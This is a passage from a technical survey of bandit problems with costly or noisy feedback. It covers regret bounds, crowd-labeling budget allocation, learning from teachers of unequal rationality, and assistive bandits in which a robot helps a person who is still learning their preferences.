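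With fewer rounds, the planner did much worse than it should have. One query raises the expected reward of each later round from 0.5 to 0.625, so paying for it is worthwhile with six or more rounds. But with 15 rounds, the planner still rated not paying higher after 100,000 simulations. A query is worthwhile only if the agent uses the answer well in nearly every later round, and in most simulated futures the agent makes mistakes.

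In the supplementary material to *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) repeated this test with the mind-changing cost heuristic. The heuristic came just as close to the three-query benchmark, with fewer rounds and far less computation. Their own rules did worse than chance at the usual settings. Two of these rules matched or beat the heuristic, but only after Tucker and colleagues raised a setting to values such as 50 and 250, although it is meant to be a probability.

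This is one easy problem with widely separated arms, so it doesn't show that the heuristic is generally better. On 25 random problems with five states and three actions, the planner earned 60.2 on average, compared with 55.7 for a rule that queries each action a fixed number of times and 48.5 for the heuristic. On a longer problem with ten states, the planner earned only 32.9 and the fixed rule 42.9, because the number of possible futures had grown far more than the number of simulations.

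### What near-ties cost

In the main paper, Tucker and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep worst-case regret below the order of

c^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

Suppose one arm is better than the rest by a small margin ε. Finding it takes about 1/ε² observations, which cost c/ε² in total if each costs c. Failing to find it loses about εT over T rounds. The two losses are equal at the hardest margin, ε = (c/T)^(1/3), where the agent loses about c^(1/3) · T^(2/3) whether or not it searches for the better arm. With c = 1 and a million rounds, this margin is 0.01 and the loss is on the order of 10,000.

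In an ordinary bandit, testing an arm that is worse by ε loses ε of reward per trial instead of a full fee. Finding the best arm therefore loses about 1/ε in total, and the same balancing gives a total loss of about √T, or 1,000 for a million rounds.

The constant in the proof is positive only with more than six arms. *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) had already found the same dependence of the rate on c and T, up to logarithmic factors, for a harsher setting in which rewards don't have to follow fixed probabilities. In that setting, though, the agent can buy the reward of any arm, not only the one it pulled.

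A very simple algorithm achieves this rate. Take an ordinary bandit algorithm whose regret after n rounds is at most C√n, pay for the first n rewards, and never pay again. If the average loss per round doesn't get worse after the agent stops paying, total regret is at most

c · n + C · T/√n

The best choice is n = (CT/2c)^(2/3), which gives regret of order c^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Tucker and colleagues call this the Fixed-N algorithm.

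Despite its good rate, the algorithm can be a poor rule for problems of ordinary size. With the constant that Tucker and colleagues use for two arms, a query cost of 1 and 10,000 rounds, it pays for about 3,200 observations. If the arms have success rates of 0.55 and 0.45, an agent that picked at random and never paid would lose only 500 in expected reward compared with always choosing the better arm.

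They also propose rules that adapt to the answers. Under one of them, the agent keeps paying for observations as long as another would lower an upper bound on future regret by more than c. This rule looks only one observation ahead, but the bound can fall even when the agent's choice stays the same, so it doesn't stop prematurely as the ordinary one-step rule does. In tests with two arms, it did better than the mind-changing cost heuristic when the arms differed more or there were more rounds. The heuristic stops earlier and more often settles on the wrong arm, which adds little regret when the arms are close or few rounds remain.

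The same rule can also use contexts, meaning information about the current case. An agent might be sure what to show one kind of reader but unsure about another, so it no longer makes sense to permanently stop paying for observations. In a test on Yahoo front-page news data, the rule did as well as a linear model that got all the training data for free.

### How long to explore

Fixed-N permanently stops collecting feedback, yet it avoids the linear regret that Jeon and Van Roy prove for explore-then-commit with a fixed exploration length. Its exploration length grows in proportion to T^(2/3), so as T increases, a serious mistake becomes less likely and exploration takes up a smaller share of the rounds.

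This requires knowing T. A standard remedy is to start with a guess and double it each time the agent passes it. Tucker and colleagues keep the old data when they do this, which didn't hurt performance in their experiments. With each doubling, the agent returns to exploration. Jeon and Van Roy also rule out periodic questioning, but their proof doesn't apply here because it assumes intervals of equal length, and each interval here is about twice as long as the one before.

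Their criticism therefore applies to a developer who collects a fixed amount of feedback and then deploys a system indefinitely, but not to one who collects more feedback for a longer deployment.

### The average case is easier than the worst case

In Jeon and Van Roy's simulations, regret under IDS grew roughly like √T although every question had a price. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, partly because their model isn't the active bandit, but mainly because the bound describes the worst case, where the gap between the arms is the hardest one for the given T. Jeon and Van Roy drew their instances from a uniform prior, which rarely produces such near-ties. For two arms with uniform success rates, the chance of a gap below 0.01 is about 2%.

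A heuristic calculation for a two-armed active bandit shows how much this matters. Suppose the agent splits N observations equally between the arms and then commits. A mistake is likely only if the gap is below about 1/√N. Such gaps have a probability of the order of 1/√N, and each costs at most about 1/√N per round, so the average loss is of the order of 1/N. Komiyama, Ariu and colleagues (2021), in *Rate-optimal Bayesian Simple Regret in Best Arm Identification*, prove this rate for priors that spread their weight smoothly. Their formula gives 1/(3N) for two uniform arms. Each round of exploration costs c plus an average of 1/6 in lost reward, so total regret is about

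N · (c + 1/6) + T/(3N)

The best number of observations, N, grows like √T, and so does regret. With c = 1 and a million rounds, the agent should make about 535 observations, and its regret is about 1,250. This is far below the worst case, which is on the order of 10,000.

Research on clinical trials has found the same square-root relationship. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* describes designs that weigh the cost of a trial against the benefit to future patients, whose number corresponds to the number of remaining rounds. In *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, the best trial size grows roughly with the square root of the population. In its worked example, it is best not to run a trial if the population is below 3,000.

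An agent that stops early when one arm is clearly better should do better still. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it loses about c/g² on a gap g that it resolves and gT on one that it gives up on. Averaged over uniform arms, the smaller of these losses is about 3 · c^(2/3) · T^(1/3), or 300 for a million rounds when c = 1. This is also a heuristic, not a proof. If it also holds in the two-unknown model, the √T growth of IDS is slower than the worst case requires but not the best possible on average.

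Regret can grow even more slowly when the set of arms is fixed and one arm is clearly the best. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) gives an algorithm whose regret grows like ln T in that case, and like T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, when the rewards follow no fixed pattern.

A prior that makes near-ties common would remove much of this advantage. For example, a service that chooses between two nearly identical versions of a message is always close to the worst case.

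### Planners and simple rules

The main argument for planning is that an exact planner takes account of the price of an observation and the number of rounds left, and no rule can have lower average regret if the prior is correct. Jeon and Van Roy's main objection is that planning scales badly, and the planner's results on the ten-state problem give some support to this.

Faster computers would not end the disagreement between supporters of exact planning and supporters of simple rules, because they may also have different goals. *Suboptimal Performance of the Bayes Optimal Algorithm in Frequentist Best Arm Identification* (Komiyama, 2022) studies an agent that has a fixed number of observations to find the best arm. On some problems with normally distributed rewards, the exact planner's error shrinks only like a power of the number of observations, while a simple elimination rule's error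 shrinks exponentially. The planner gives up sooner on an arm that starts badly because, on average, it gains more by saving observations for arms that are hard to tell apart. This is the right policy for someone who cares about the average over many problems, but someone responsible for a single problem where the best arm had an unlucky start may prefer the simple rule.

For two or three arms and a few dozen rounds, there is little reason not to compute the exact plan. For larger problems, the experiments support using a stopping rule that takes little compute and accounts for both the price and the horizon. Unlike IDS, both approaches require a rough estimate of how many rounds remain, and a travel agent can't know how many more trips a customer will book.

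## Feedback from teachers of unequal reliability

The models so far treat every yes as a true report of the person's preference. But people sometimes press the wrong button, misread the question or give an opinion about a place they know nothing about. A travel agent may also be able to ask several people, such as the customer, the customer's partner and a paid assistant, who make mistakes at different rates and charge different amounts. Each answer is then evidence about the teacher's reliability as well as the customer's preference, and the agent has to decide whom to ask.

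### What mistakes do to the Beta update

Suppose a teacher reports the answer correctly with probability 0.8 and reverses it otherwise. If the preference probability is θ, the agent hears a yes with probability

0.8θ + 0.2(1 − θ)

Multiplying a flat prior by this expression gives the posterior after one yes:

0.8 · Beta(2, 1) + 0.2 · Beta(1, 2)

The first part covers the case in which the yes was genuine, and the second covers the case in which the teacher reversed a no. The mean is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, compared with 0.667 for a teacher who never makes mistakes. The answer provides 0.062 nats of information about θ, roughly a third of the 0.193 nats from a perfect teacher.

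No single Beta distribution matches this mixture exactly. After a second yes, the mixture has three components, Beta(3, 1), Beta(2, 2) and Beta(1, 3), with weights of 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05 and an overall mean of 0.68. After n answers about one item, it has n + 1 components, which is still easy to compute as long as the agent knows each teacher's error rate.

If a teacher is right 80% of the time, the rate of yeses settles at 0.2 + 0.6θ, where θ is the preference probability. An agent that ignores the teacher's mistakes therefore estimates a θ of 0.9 as 0.74. This does little harm if all the answers come from one teacher, because every estimate shrinks towards one half by the same factor and the arms keep their order. With several teachers, the order can change. Suppose two arms always produce outcome 1 and have preference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. If a teacher who is right 70% of the time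 answers about the first arm and a perfect teacher answers about the second, the estimates approach 0.66 and 0.80, and the agent settles on the worse arm.

### When the agent doesn't know who is reliable

Now suppose the teacher's reliability, ρ, is also unknown and has a uniform prior. The probability of a yes is ρθ + (1 − ρ)(1 − θ), which has the same form as the chance that an outcome matches the person's preference in the two-unknown model. The agent again learns nothing about θ alone from a single yes. The yes only links the two unknowns, so that the person probably wants the item if the teacher is usually right and probably doesn't if the teacher is usually wrong.

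More answers can show the agent which teachers agree with each other, but not which of them to believe. The formula gives the same result if θ becomes 1 − θ and ρ becomes 1 − ρ, so two explanations fit any set of answers equally well. Either the teachers are mostly right, or they are mostly wrong and every preference is the opposite. With uniform priors on everything, the mean of θ stays at exactly 0.5 even after a thousand unanimous yeses.

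The usual remedy is to assume that most teachers are better than chance, for example by using a Beta(4, 1) prior on reliability, which has a mean of 0.8. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising emotions, uses Beta(10, 2), which has a mean of 0.83. This prior also keeps the reliability estimate for an annotator with few answers from going to 0 or 1.

In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the same formula for people's choices between language-model responses. They prove that their method recovers each annotator's reliability under ideal conditions, but only if the model's predicted preferences are not all exactly one half. This condition is needed because a careful annotator's answers would look like coin tosses if opinion were evenly split on every question.

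### Labels from a crowd

Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014), in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, put Beta priors on both items and teachers. The teachers are online workers whom the agent hires to label data, for example to say whether each photo shows an adult. An item's θ is the share of fully reliable workers who would say yes, and the majority view among them counts as the correct label. This share is close to 1 for a photo of a 30-year-old and close to one half for a photo of someone nearly 18.

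A worker's reliability is the probability of giving the same label as a randomly chosen, fully reliable worker. A worker with a reliability of 0.5 is guessing, and one with a reliability of 0 always gives the opposite label, perhaps after misunderstanding the instructions. Chen and colleagues normally use a Beta(1, 1) prior for each item and a Beta(4, 1) prior for each worker.

Each label uses one unit of a fixed budget, and at each step the agent chooses which worker should label which item. It is rewarded only for the number of items it labels correctly at the end, so it never has to give up reward to learn.

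The exact posterior soon becomes unmanageable, because every answer links an item to a worker, who is linked to other items. Chen and colleagues therefore replace it after each answer with two separate Beta distributions, one for the item and one for the worker, with the correct means and variances. After one yes from a new worker, the belief about a new item becomes approximately Beta(1.36, 0.91). Its mean is 0.6, and its parameters sum to 2.27, whereas a perfectly reliable yes would have raised the total from 2 to 3. The belief about the worker stays the same, because the agent's prior belief about the item favored neither answer.

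If a second new worker also says yes, that worker's mean reliability rises from 0.80 to 0.81, and if the worker says no, it falls to 0.79. The agent thus learns whom to trust without ever seeing a correct label. But the approximate update never revises the first worker's reliability, which under the exact posterior would also rise to 0.81 when the second worker agreed. As a result, the first worker to answer about a new item gains no reliability for being right, and the order of the answers affects the result.

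### The optimistic knowledge gradient

The agent's confidence in an item is the probability that its best guess at the label is correct. If P is the probability that θ is at least one half, confidence is the larger of P and 1 − P. The expected final accuracy equals the starting confidence plus the expected change in confidence from each label, so Chen and colleagues can treat each change as the reward for buying that label. Dynamic programming then gives the best policy, but only for very small problems.

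Their example for a single remaining label has three items and fully reliable workers. The first row below adds an item without any labels.

| Labels so far | Belief | Confidence | Change after a yes | Change after a no | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | +0.250 | +0.250 | 0.250 |
| Yes | Beta(2, 1) | 0.750 | +0.125 | −0.250 | 0 |
| Yes, yes | Beta(3, 1) | 0.875 | +0.063 | −0.188 | 0 |
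| Yes, no | Beta(2, 2) | 0.500 | +0.188 | +0.188 | 0.188 |

The knowledge gradient, the one-step rule from earlier sections, picks the item with the highest expected change. This is the right choice for the last label, but the rule fails before then. The expected change is exactly zero for every item whose votes aren't tied, because one more answer can't reverse the majority. Once no item has tied votes, they all score zero and the rule can't distinguish between them. If it then defaults to the first item on the list, it keeps requesting labels for that item forever, and picking at random instead does little better than choosing items at random throughout.

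Chen and colleagues' solution is to score each item by the better of its two possible changes instead of the average:

1. For every pair of an item and a worker, work out the new beliefs after a yes and after a no.
2. Calculate how much each answer would change the confidence in the item.
3. Give the pair the larger of the two changes as its score.
4. Ask the worker in the highest-scoring pair about the item, and update the beliefs about both.
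5. When the budget runs out, label an item yes if the first parameter of its Beta distribution is at least as large as the second.

The items in the table score 0.250, 0.125, 0.063 and 0.188. The agent therefore labels every item once, then looks for disagreements and tries to settle them, up to a point. An item on which workers are split three to three scores 0.137, still above an item with one label. At four to four the score falls to 0.123, and the agent moves on to the item with one label.

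With fully reliable workers, every score is positive and shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate, so the agent eventually returns to every item. Chen and colleagues use this to prove that accuracy approaches 100% as the budget grows, but they have no such proof for workers of unequal reliability. The optimism is needed because a version that scores each item by the worse of its two changes also gets stuck on a single item.

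In simulations with 21 items and a budget of five labels per item, the agent assigned fewer labels to the most ambiguous items than to moderately difficult ones. With a budget of fifty labels per item, the most ambiguous item received the most labels. The choice of prior mattered mainly when the items were heavily skewed toward one label. When their true distribution was Beta(4, 1), so that most labels were yes, an agent with a uniform prior needed at least 16 labels per item to match one with the correct prior.

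The test on real data used 800 pairs of sentences. For each pair, ten of 164 workers had said whether the second sentence followed from the first. With Beta(4, 1) priors on the workers, the agent reached 92.05% accuracy using 40% of the labels, an average of four per pair. It was far more accurate than the other methods at small budgets, and also did much better than a version that treated all workers as equally good. Its accuracy fell slightly as it used more labels. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the fixed data set, because the agent could use only the labels that workers had already given and gradually ran out of good choices.

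Zhang, Ma and Sugiyama (2018), in *Bandit-Based Task Assignment for Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing*, found a smaller advantage for the optimistic rule. They used the same sentence pairs but filled in the missing labels by computer, so that any worker could label any pair. All the methods they compared did very well, which they attributed to the large number of reliable workers. The optimistic rule did worse when a worker's reliability depended on the subject. In one simulation, each worker was right 90% of the time on one type of task, 30% on another and 60% on the rest. The optimistic rule approached its best accuracy more slowly than their own method, even when they ran the rule separately for each type. Their method also did better on 204 real questions about sports, make-up and cooking.

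A single reliability number also assumes that an annotator is as likely to turn a yes into a no as a no into a yes. An annotator who says yes to be polite makes only the second kind of mistake. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead estimates a table of error rates for each annotator, which can capture this, but the agent then has more parameters to estimate from the same answers.

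### Mistakes that depend on the difference in value

In the crowd model, worker reliability is the same for every item. When people compare two things, though, they probably make more mistakes if the two are nearly equally good. The logistic model of choice, also known as the Boltzmann model, builds this in. If items i and j have values U(i) and U(j), and the teacher's rationality is k, the teacher picks i with probability

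1 / (1 + exp(−k · (U(i) − U(j))))

A teacher with k = 0 guesses at random. As k grows, the teacher becomes more likely to pick the better item. For any one teacher, this is the Bradley–Terry model with exp(k · U) as an item's strength. Only differences in value affect the answers, so comparisons can never reveal the absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

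| Rationality | Picks the better item when values differ by 1 | Picks the better item when values differ by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 50.75% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 4 | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 50 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

Treating a mixed group as one teacher can produce badly wrong value estimates under this model. Suppose half the answers come from someone who guesses and half from someone who is always right. The group picks the better item 75% of the time, however much the items differ in value. An agent that assumes a single teacher with a rationality of 1 will conclude that every pair of items differs by 1.1. These differences can't all be correct for three items of different value, because the gap between the best and the worst must equal the sum of the other two gaps.

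### Why a less reliable teacher can be more informative

Freedman and colleagues give an example in which perfect answers aren't enough. A program recommends AI conferences to a PhD student, for whom application papers have a relevance of 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. ICLR offers 80% application and 20% theory papers, for an average of 6.6. ICML offers 20% application and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6.

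If application papers were worth 6 instead of 8, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and ICML would be the better choice. The three categories rank in the same order in both cases, so a professor who never makes mistakes would answer every comparison the same way in both. The program therefore could not learn which conference to recommend, no matter how many comparisons it asked for.

A teacher's mistakes solve this problem because they are more likely when the difference is small. Suppose the program considers the two cases equally likely and values ICLR at 5.8 and ICML at 5.4. It asks a professor with a rationality of 1 to compare application and benchmark papers, and the professor picks benchmark papers. The probability of this mistake is 27% if the difference is small and 5% if it is large. The chance that the difference is small therefore rises to 85%, and the estimates become 5.24 for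 ICLR and 5.26 for ICML, which puts ICML slightly ahead. Twenty such answers would distinguish the two cases about 93% of the time.

Too much noise also makes answers useless, as the table shows. When the agent already has a rough estimate of the difference in value between two items, the best teacher for refining it has a rationality of about 2.4 divided by that difference. This value maximises the statistical information (the Fisher information) in each answer. Such a teacher picks the worse item about once in twelve comparisons.

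The best teacher also changes as the agent learns. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent that learned how much cleanliness, vegan options and spicy food matter in a restaurant. For each of 100 comparisons, it chose from 21 teachers, with rationalities from 0 to 4, the one whose answer it expected to improve its beliefs the most. Over 100 repetitions, this led to more accurate beliefs than always asking the most rational teacher, choosing one at random or always asking a teacher with a rationality of 1. The agent began with highly rational teachers, whose answers quickly showed which features were good or bad, then moved to less rational ones to learn how good or bad each feature was.

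Barnett and colleagues also prove that beliefs converge on the true values if the comparisons are random and every teacher's rationality is positive and finite. The proof fails at zero rationality, where the teacher guesses and conveys nothing, and at infinite rationality, where the teacher makes no mistakes and conveys only the order of the values. Convergence also depends on mistakes becoming rarer as differences in value grow, in exactly the way the model assumes. If a teacher makes mistakes at a constant rate because of slips of the finger, those mistakes contain no information about the size of a difference, and an agent that uses the logistic model will misread them.

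### The hidden-utility bandit

Barnett and colleagues' agent only learns. It has no arms to pull, pays nothing for answers and looks one question ahead. The hidden-utility bandit adds what is missing. It consists of:

- a set of items, each with a hidden value;
- a set of arms, each of which produces the items with fixed but unknown probabilities;
- a set of teachers, each with a rationality and a price, who all share the same values.

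In each round, the agent either pulls an arm or asks a teacher. If it pulls an arm, it sees which item comes out and receives the item's value as reward, but it doesn't see that value. If it asks a teacher, it loses an amount of reward that depends on the teacher, and the teacher compares two items drawn at random. The agent tries to maximise its total discounted reward.

Here, values belong to items, whereas in Jeon and Van Roy's model each arm has its own preference probability. One answer about application papers therefore helps the agent judge every conference that publishes them.

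Freedman and colleagues' agent uses a grid instead of Beta priors, because logistic errors and shared items don't lead to a simple update like adding one to a count. The agent has a finite list of possible worlds, each with a value for every item and a set of probabilities for every arm. After an observation, it multiplies the probability of each world by how likely the observation was in that world, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one, as in the example with the two values for application papers.

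The agent chooses actions using Monte Carlo tree search, the method Schulze and Evans used for the active bandit. When a simulation reaches the edge of the search tree, the agent estimates the remaining reward by assuming it will always pull the arm that looks best at that point.

Freedman and colleagues tested the planner on 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. Each version had three conferences and three professors with rationalities of 0, 0.01 and 50. Asking a professor used up a round but had no other penalty. The planner earned the highest discounted reward and learned the values most accurately. The other strategies explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then committed to one conference. Those that explored for 100 or 200 steps found the best conference about as often as the planner but earned less.

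Letting the planner choose which professor to ask made a large difference. When it could decide only when to ask, and a random professor answered, it pulled all three arms about equally often and usually failed to find the best one. In another test, Freedman and colleagues increased the penalty for asking a professor. The planner asked less, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less reward.

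These results are weaker evidence for planning than they seem. The fixed-schedule competitors relied on the professor with a rationality of 0.01, who picks the better category at most 52% of the time with the values in the example. They would have been much stronger if they had asked the professor with a rationality of 50. Freedman and colleagues also report a discount factor of 0.99 for these problems, which puts 87% of the total weight on the first 200 steps, so an agent that explores for that long can gain little from what it learns.

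The test also provides little evidence about the benefits of noise. Freedman and colleagues write that asking the professor with a rationality of 0.01 can sometimes be more informative than asking the one with a rationality of 50. This is true in principle, but even with a thousand comparisons by the noisier professor, the agent could tell a difference of 3 from a difference of 1 only about 56% of the time. The planner probably benefited from choosing its teacher mostly because it could avoid the two professors who were guessing or nearly guessing.

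### A vaccine trial in which testing didn't pay

Freedman and colleagues' second application is a simulated trial of COVID-19 vaccines. The arms are two vaccines and no vaccine, and the items are a patient's symptoms. A symptom survey, an antigen test and a PCR test serve as the teachers, with rationalities of 0.36, 1.32 and 2.54 and prices of 0.006, 0.21 and 0.31, respectively. The prices are based on real costs.

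| Arm | No symptoms (value 8) | Cough (value 3) | Fever (value 0.5) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine A | 90% | 10% | 0% | 7.50 |
| Vaccine B | 60% | 30% | 10% | 5.75 |
| No vaccine | 50% | 30% | 20% | 5.00 |

The planner identified Vaccine A as the best arm and ran few tests. A baseline that pulled arms at random and never tested learned nothing, but it earned slightly more reward on average. Freedman and colleagues suggest that this was because it avoided the high cost of testing.

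The prices alone can't explain this, because they are tiny compared with the value of a pull. More reward is lost because a round used for a test earns nothing else. Random pulls earn 6.08 per round on average. An agent that used about 18% of its rounds, weighted by the discount, for PCR tests and gave Vaccine A in all the rest would earn the same average. The planner probably also lost reward by giving the wrong vaccine while still learning.

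Freedman and colleagues still count the planner as the best method because a trial should also find the most effective vaccine. That goal is sensible, but the model's reward doesn't include it. A trial's results benefit later patients, and discounting gives them almost no weight. Finding the best vaccine in this example also doesn't require knowing how much worse one outcome is than another. Vaccine A leads to no symptoms most often and never to fever, so it is enough to know that a cough is worse than no symptoms and a fever is worse than a cough.

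### Estimating rationality and dealing with disagreement

Barnett and colleagues assume that the agent knows each teacher's rationality. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate it by asking all the teachers about the same pair of items, one of which is known to be better. If one teacher picks the better item 73% of the time and another 95%, the log-odds are about 1 and 3, so the second teacher is about three times as rational. But their rationalities could be 1 and 3 or 0.1 and 0.3, depending on how much the items differ in value. Doubling every value and halving every rationality would not change the probability of any answer.

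The agent needs other information to set the scale, such as a known highest and lowest value. Without it, the agent can't compare the benefit of an answer with the teacher's price.

In a test with two teachers whose true rationalities were 0.01 and 1, Freedman and colleagues scaled the larger estimate to 1 and found a mean squared error of 0.061 over 100 simulations. The scaling removes nearly all the error for the better teacher, so the estimate for the other was typically off by 0.25 or more, against a true value of 0.01. Freedman and colleagues call the estimates accurate, and they are good enough to tell a guesser from an expert, but not to choose between two moderately noisy teachers.

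The grid of possible worlds also limits the method to small sets of items. With three items, ten possible values for each, and three arms whose probabilities vary in steps of 0.1, there are about 287 million worlds. Freedman and colleagues use coarser grids and approximate the beliefs with samples. They acknowledge that problems on the scale of language models would need a different way of representing beliefs.

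The most serious limitation is the assumption that all the teachers want the same thing. Freedman and colleagues cite three language-model projects in which annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Under this assumption, the agent has to treat every such disagreement as somebody's mistake.

Suppose seven of ten people love spicy food and three hate it. An agent that uses the crowd model will conclude that the three are unreliable. If it puts their reliability at 0.2 and one of them says no to a new spicy dish, it will count that answer as evidence that the dish is good and raise its estimate from 0.5 to 0.6. The logistic model wouldn't reverse their answers, because rationality can't fall below zero, but it would treat the three as guessers and stop asking them. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of rationality could also correlate with seniority, education or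 cultural background, so that an agent rarely consults some groups.

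## Feedback from a person who is still learning what they like

A person who has never eaten durian doesn't yet know whether they like it, unlike the unreliable teachers, who have fixed values but make mistakes when reporting them. This person may order durian once, dislike it and never order it again, and both decisions are sensible given what they knew at the time. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies how a robot can help such a person when it observes only their choices.

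### The assistive bandit

Each arm pleases the person with a fixed probability θ, which neither the person nor the robot knows. A round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, using what they remember of earlier arms and rewards.
2. The robot pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and receives a reward of 1 or 0. The robot doesn't see the reward.

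For example, the robot might fetch lunch. The person asks for a dish, the robot brings that dish or another, and the person learns whether they like it by eating it. Their shared goal is as many good lunches as possible.

The person can hold Beta beliefs too, starting from Beta(1, 1) for each arm. A rule such as Thompson sampling then turns these beliefs into suggestions. The robot knows how often it has pulled each arm but not how many of the pulls pleased the person. After 12 pulls of each of four arms, the person's belief about each arm could be any of 13 Beta distributions, so there are 28,561 possible combinations across the four arms. The robot therefore needs a belief about the person's beliefs. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* (2026), Chan recalls that this nesting made the standard planning methods impractical.

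### What a learner's choices reveal

Chan and colleagues first consider an observer who doesn't help the person, but sees which arms they pull and has to work out the arms' values. They call this problem the inverse bandit. The usual approach, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the person already knows what they like and picks it except for occasional mistakes.

Suppose a person choosing between two arms, A and B, picks A five times in a row. One observer assumes the person knows which arm is better and picks it 95% of the time. Each choice of A multiplies the odds that A is better by 19, so five choices raise even odds to about 2.5 million to one.

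Another observer assumes a greedy learner with uniform priors, who happened to start with A and leaves it only if its posterior mean falls below 0.5. Such a person would have left after a failure in the first round, so A has probably done fairly well. But they have never tried B, so this observer puts the chance that A is better at only 72%.

Chan and colleagues measured this overconfidence with four arms, uniform priors and five choices by simulated people. They used five learning rules:

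- The mostly greedy person picks the arm with the best record 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise.
- The win-stay, lose-shift person repeats an arm that has just given a 1 and switches at random after a 0.
- Two others follow Thompson sampling and the Gittins index.
- The upper-credible-limit person adds a bonus for uncertainty and some randomness, a rule that other researchers had proposed as a model of human choice.

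The table shows the log-density of the true values of θ under the observer's posterior. Their log-density under the prior is 0, so a negative number means that the observer would have done better to ignore the choices.

| Person's learning rule | Observer assumes the correct rule | Observer assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
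| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |

Ignoring learning made the posterior worse than the prior for three of the five. The correct rule always gave a better posterior, but it barely helped with Thompson sampling, because five partly random choices contain little information about the rewards.

### Helping someone who knows, and someone who doesn't

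Helping a person who already knows their preferences is easy. The robot counts suggestions and pulls the most frequent one. If the person suggests the best arm with probability f* and arm i with a lower probability fᵢ, Chan and colleagues prove that total expected regret never exceeds the sum, over the other arms, of

(how much worse arm i is than the best) / (√f* − √fᵢ)²

If four arms have values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and a person suggests the best one 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, the bound on regret is 1.9 for any number of rounds. In an ordinary bandit problem, by contrast, regret over T rounds must grow at least as fast as log T. Helping a person who is still learning can't be easier than that, because the robot can learn about the rewards only through the person.

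The same counting robot can fail permanently with a person who is still learning what they like. Suppose a familiar dish pleases the person 40% of the time, and they know this. A new dish would please them 90% of the time, but they start with a Beta(1, 1) belief about it. They are greedy, so they ask for the new dish first. With probability 0.1 it disappoints them, their estimate falls to 0.33, and they ask for the familiar dish instead. If the robot breaks the resulting tie in favour of the latest request, it brings the familiar dish. The person then learns nothing more about the new dish and keeps asking for the familiar one, so the robot counts more and more requests for it. They lose 0.5 per lunch forever. Because this happens with probability 0.1, the expected loss is at least 0.05 per lunch, however long they continue.

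A person who chooses greedily could get stuck in the same way without the robot. The robot errs by treating repeated requests as independent evidence. This works when the person is informed, because their mistakes cancel out over many rounds, but a person who is still learning what they like can repeat one early mistake indefinitely.

Chan and colleagues change the robot's strategy slightly. The robot still follows the most frequent suggestion, but it also pulls every arm at scheduled times that become rarer. For instance, it could try the arms in turn in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which would take up 1% of the first 10,000 rounds and 0.1% of the first million. One good experience of the new dish would raise the person's estimate from 0.33 to 0.5, and they would start asking for it again. Chan and colleagues prove that with this schedule, average regret per round shrinks to zero for anyone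 who suggests the arm with the best record more often than any other, even if the robot doesn't know the rest of the person's learning rule.

*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the same trap in recommender systems. A user who misjudges the best item may reject it and so lose the chance to correct the misjudgement. In the paper's model, the system shows two items at a time and sees only which one the user picks. The paper's algorithm has regret that grows like T^(1/2 + γ), up to constants and logarithms, where T is the number of rounds and γ is higher for users who learn more slowly. Over a million rounds, this is on the order of 1,000 for γ = 0 and 32,000 for γ = 0.25. At γ = 0.5, the user's estimates may never converge to the true values, and regret is linear in T.

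### Staying after a win, switching after a loss

Win-stay, lose-shift is a poor way to learn alone. With two arms that succeed 90% and 50% of the time, the person stays with the first for ten rounds on average and with the second for two. They therefore spend a sixth of all rounds on the worse arm, which lowers their average reward by 0.067 per round. They never improve with experience because the rule uses only the last reward.

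Yet this person is ideal to assist, because their next suggestion reveals the reward from the arm the robot has just pulled. The reward was 1 if they suggest that arm again and 0 if they suggest anything else. The following sequence has three arms, and the robot starts with a Beta(1, 1) belief about each.

| Round | Person suggests | What the robot infers | Updated belief | Robot pulls | Reward (hidden) |
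|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – | – | A | 1 |
| 2 | A | A gave 1 | A: Beta(2, 1) | A | 0 |
| 3 | B | A gave 0 | A: Beta(2, 2) | B | 0 |
| 4 | A | B gave 0 | B: Beta(1, 2) | C | 1 |
| 5 | C | C gave 1 | C: Beta(2, 1) | C | 0 |
| 6 | B | C gave 0 | C: Beta(2, 2) | A | 1 |

In round 6, the person suggests B, the arm with the worst record, because they choose at random after a loss. A robot that counted suggestions would favour A, which received three of the six. The decoding robot infers that A and C have identical records and that B's is worse.

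When the robot chooses an arm, it knows every earlier reward, so it can follow any ordinary bandit rule. Chan and colleagues conclude that the pair can match the lowest regret possible in the ordinary problem. The person doesn't need a sensible rule. They could suggest arm 1 after every reward of 1 and arm 2 after every 0, which would be useless without a robot but would convey just as much. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paperclip maker gave up a little reward to teach the robot, but here the person can signal without giving up any, because the robot doesn't have to follow the suggestion.

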